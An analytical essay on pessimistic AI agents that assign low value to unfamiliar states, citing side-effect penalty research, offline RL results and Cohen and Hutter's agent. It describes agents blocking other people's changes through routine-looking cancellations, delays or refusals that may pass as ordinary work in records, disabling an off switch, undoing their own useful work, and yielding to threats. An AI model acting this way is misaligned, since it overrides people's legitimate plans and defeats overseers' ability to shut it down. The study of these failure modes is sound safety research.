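Unfamiliar states can arise from events outside an agent's plans, such as when people invent things, governments change laws, or rivers flood. The pessimistic rule gives an unfamiliar state a low value whatever causes it, so the agent has a reason to prevent such states as well as to avoid causing them. Similarly, a person who assigns a low value to every lie in the world has a reason to stop other people from lying, which a rule against lying would not give them.

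Suppose an agent orders supplies for a laboratory where a chemist will probably invent a new kind of diamond. The agent's best guess is that the world with this invention is worth 11, but the lowest plausible value is 0. If the agent cancels the chemist's next order, she will give up, and the world will stay familiar and be worth 4. An agent that acts on its best guess lets her continue, but a pessimistic agent cancels the order because it acts on the lowest plausible value.

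The agent might instead weigh the floor by the probability p that she succeeds. Say the world is worth 5 if she fails without interference, and canceling the order lowers that value by 1. With a floor of 0, letting her continue is worth 5(1 − p), so the agent cancels if p is above 20%. With a floor of −95, it cancels if p is above 1%. Lowering the floor to make the agent more careful in its own plans therefore also gives it more reason to interfere with other people's plans.

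A pessimistic agent would also assign a low worst-case value to any method of preventing change that it had never seen. It therefore favors routine methods, such as canceling an order, delaying, refusing or withholding help, which may look like ordinary work to anyone who reads the records.

### Agents that block other people's changes

The closest experiments come from research on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way to a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested agents that receive, at each step,

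r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s has moved from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of this penalty. One choice of d, *relative reachability*, is the average, over all possible states, of how much harder each state is to reach from s than from s′.

The starting state is a natural baseline for the penalty, but it can lead an agent to block changes that other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which takes equally long whether or not it removes the dish from the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish away, because once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior,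 while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the score was close to 1, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state, didn't make the agent interfere. The agent could never return to that state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices.

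*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem formally. An agent has an *interference incentive* if, when its only reward is the extra reward for avoiding side effects, some policy earns more than the default policy, such as doing nothing. A pessimistic agent can have this incentive. If it loses a point whenever the world enters an uncovered state, and has no other reward, then canceling the chemist's order scores higher than doing nothing.

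The agents in the 2020 paper earned extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks. In one example, the world changes permanently at the next step unless the agent prevents it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent prevents the change unless tasks that need the new state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the old one. It does this because it can still allow the change later.

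In the sushi restaurant, an agent that calculated this reward exactly interfered once per episode. It stopped interfering when it got credit only for tasks that would also have been possible by default. When a neural network approximated the reward, the same correction reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode without increasing side effects in the other test environments. These agents took the sushi because eating it removes options, not because a meal is unfamiliar. Their behavior is evidence that a penalty on states can lead an agent to block people's actions, but not that pessimism about uncovered states has done so.

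### The survival instinct

Experiments on offline learning test pessimism more directly. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports results from about 16,000 agents trained on recorded data with five algorithms. Each agent learned from either the true rewards or one of three wrong versions: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. The table shows average scores for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling.

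| Recorded data | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed | Imitating the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, many policies | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| Running robot, mixed quality | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |

On the first set of data, the agents did better with wrong rewards than with the true one. The recordings end when the hopper falls, and the researchers removed the falls themselves before training on wrong rewards. Removing them made little difference with the true reward, which then gave a score of 88.1. A pessimistic learner gives low values to whatever the data don't contain, so it looks for a policy that stays within the data as long as possible, which for the hopper means staying upright. With wrong rewards, the hopper stayed up for almost all of the 1,000 steps, compared with an average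 of 457 in the data.

The researchers call this tendency a *survival instinct*. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes the recorded reward among policies that never leave the data. If all those policies are good, the reward hardly matters. Data from many policies include more ways to stay upright, some of them slow, so the agent needs the true reward to choose well. All recordings of the running robot last equally long, so how long it survives doesn't indicate how fast it runs.

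The results depend partly on the true reward, because the researchers tried up to four degrees of pessimism for each dataset and reward and kept the one that scored best on the true reward. A designer who knew only the wrong reward couldn't have done this.

The survival instinct is useful if the data show only what people want. When the researchers removed unsafe moments from other recordings, ordinary pessimistic learners with no explicit safety rule met the safety limit in about half of 16 tasks. But the agent may also preserve things people want to change. The researchers warn that it can pick up racial or gender bias from the data, and that relabeling the data with a different reward won't easily correct this.

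The hopper also shows that a pessimistic agent can actively prevent change. It would fall if it did nothing, so it works at every step to stay up. By the same reasoning, an agent whose data came from a world without the chemist's invention would have reason to work against her. Giving the recorded states new rewards might not remove this incentive, because the agent assigns the low value to states that aren't in the data.

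### Cohen and Hutter's agent

Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem is about events the agent might be the first to cause. In a corollary, "Change is useless", they also show that causing such an event probably has no value to the agent as a means of getting reward. Both results rest on the rival world model in which rewards stop once the event happens. Their definitions also imply that preventing the event can be valuable, though neither result covers prevention.

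In their definition, an event is a set of histories that each end with an action by the agent. These histories include everything the agent has observed, so one possible event is "the agent acts after hearing that the chemist has succeeded", whatever the action is. The rival model for this event predicts zero reward after her success, even if the agent played no part in it.

Suppose letting her continue is worth 0.6 under the true model, and she will succeed in 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, letting her continue is worth about 0.38 under the rival model, because that model gives no reward after she succeeds. If canceling her order is worth 0.5 under both models, a pessimistic agent that keeps both models cancels the order.

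Three features of the design limit this incentive:

- **New methods of obstruction have rivals too.** If nobody has ever canceled an order, a rival model may predict zero reward from the first cancellation onward. Canceling is then worth 0, and the agent lets the chemist continue. If the mentor has often canceled orders, this protection is gone.
- **The mentor sometimes takes over.** When the mentor's way of acting seems better than the agent's best plan, the agent sometimes defers, and the mentor can then restore the order.
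- **The fear ends once the change has happened.** If the chemist succeeds anyway, every plan is worth 0 under the rival model, so the agent defers to the mentor. The next positive reward then rules that model out.

A pessimistic agent is most likely to try to stop a change that hasn't happened yet and that it can prevent by familiar means. If it succeeds, it never gets the evidence that would correct its pessimism.

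### Threats that use unfamiliar states

A low value for unfamiliar states also gives power to anyone who can create them. This follows from the rule itself. Suppose an agent values the familiar world at 5 and unfamiliar states at −95. A stranger demands something that would lower the familiar world's value to the agent by 3, and threatens to make a new kind of diamond if the agent refuses. If the agent thinks he will carry out the threat with probability q, refusing is worth 5 − 100q and giving in is worth 2, so it gives in when q is above 3%. Under the strict pessimistic rule, it gives in if there is any plausible chance that he will carry out the threat.

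The stranger can make this threat without harming anyone or knowing what the agent wants. His diamond might be harmless or even valuable, and a best-guess agent that expected it to be valuable would want him to make it. Threats of this kind are also easy to believe, because people usually hesitate to carry out costly or criminal threats, and making a new diamond may be neither.

People sometimes protect themselves by becoming known for never giving in, which leaves others with little reason to threaten them. A pessimistic agent would find it hard to adopt this policy, because its plausible set may include a stranger who carries out his threat regardless of the agent's reputation. The floor for refusing is then −95.

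A higher floor reduces the stranger's power. If the floor were 3, the agent would never value refusing at less than 3, so it would reject a demand that left it with 2. But it would also be less cautious about its own plans.

### Counting only the agent's own changes

One remedy is to penalize only unfamiliar things the agent itself causes. The agent then has no reason to stop the chemist, but its designer has to define what counts as causing something. A definition that counts only the agent's last action lets the agent avoid the penalty by persuading someone else to take the final step. But if every influence counts, selling the chemist her usual supplies makes the agent a cause of her invention, so it has a reason to stop selling them.

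A more precise penalty compares the actual state with the one the agent predicts would result if it did nothing, and applies only to unfamiliar things missing from the predicted state. The chemist's diamond appears in both states, so canceling her order would not reduce the penalty. The agent has to compare the states item by item. If it checked only whether the goal's definition covered each state, the chemist's success would leave the predicted state uncovered too, and the agent could then add any new thing of its own without a penalty.

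Krakovna and colleagues found that the choice of default brings other problems. These are their results for relative reachability, when the penalty counts only lost options and options that take longer to reach count for less:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on a belt | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes it from the person | saves the vase | leaves it working |
| Inaction from the start | leaves it | saves the vase, then puts it back | disables it |
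| Inaction at the last step only | leaves it | saves the vase | not tested |

In the vase test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Similarly, a pessimistic agent might finish a useful new machine, collect its reward and then take the machine apart.

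The off switch would have ended the episode before the agent reached its goal. Disabling the switch gives the agent more options than it would have had by default, so a penalty on lost options doesn't discourage this. Penalizing gained options as well as lost ones kept the agent from disabling the switch, but it can also discourage useful changes.

Comparing each state with inaction at the last step removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, but it can also remove its reason to prevent delayed harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door to go to a store. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. Even if the penalty for opening the door includes this predicted damage, the broken vase becomes the default once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close it. They recommend comparing with inaction from the start and relying on the task reward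 to discourage the agent from undoing its own work. For example, the agent could earn a reward for as long as the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt.

"Doing nothing" isn't always a sensible default either. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. An agent that compares the result of each action with that crash receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

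Chance makes the comparison even harder. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere in the 10% of cases where the visitor would knock it over, and it should avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. It therefore needs to know what would have happened on this occasion, and it can't learn this from an average over possible visits. A simulation can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

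Even a perfect comparison with the default has a drawback when other people's changes are harmful. If a stranger is about to release a new disease that the agent's goal doesn't cover, the disease is part of the default, so the agent has no reason to stop him.

The comparison also protects the agent from only some threats. If the stranger will make his diamond unless the agent pays him, the diamond appears when the agent does nothing, so refusing to pay adds no penalty. But he can instead threaten to make it if the agent carries on with its task. The diamond then doesn't appear when the agent does nothing, so the agent can avoid the penalty only by stopping work.
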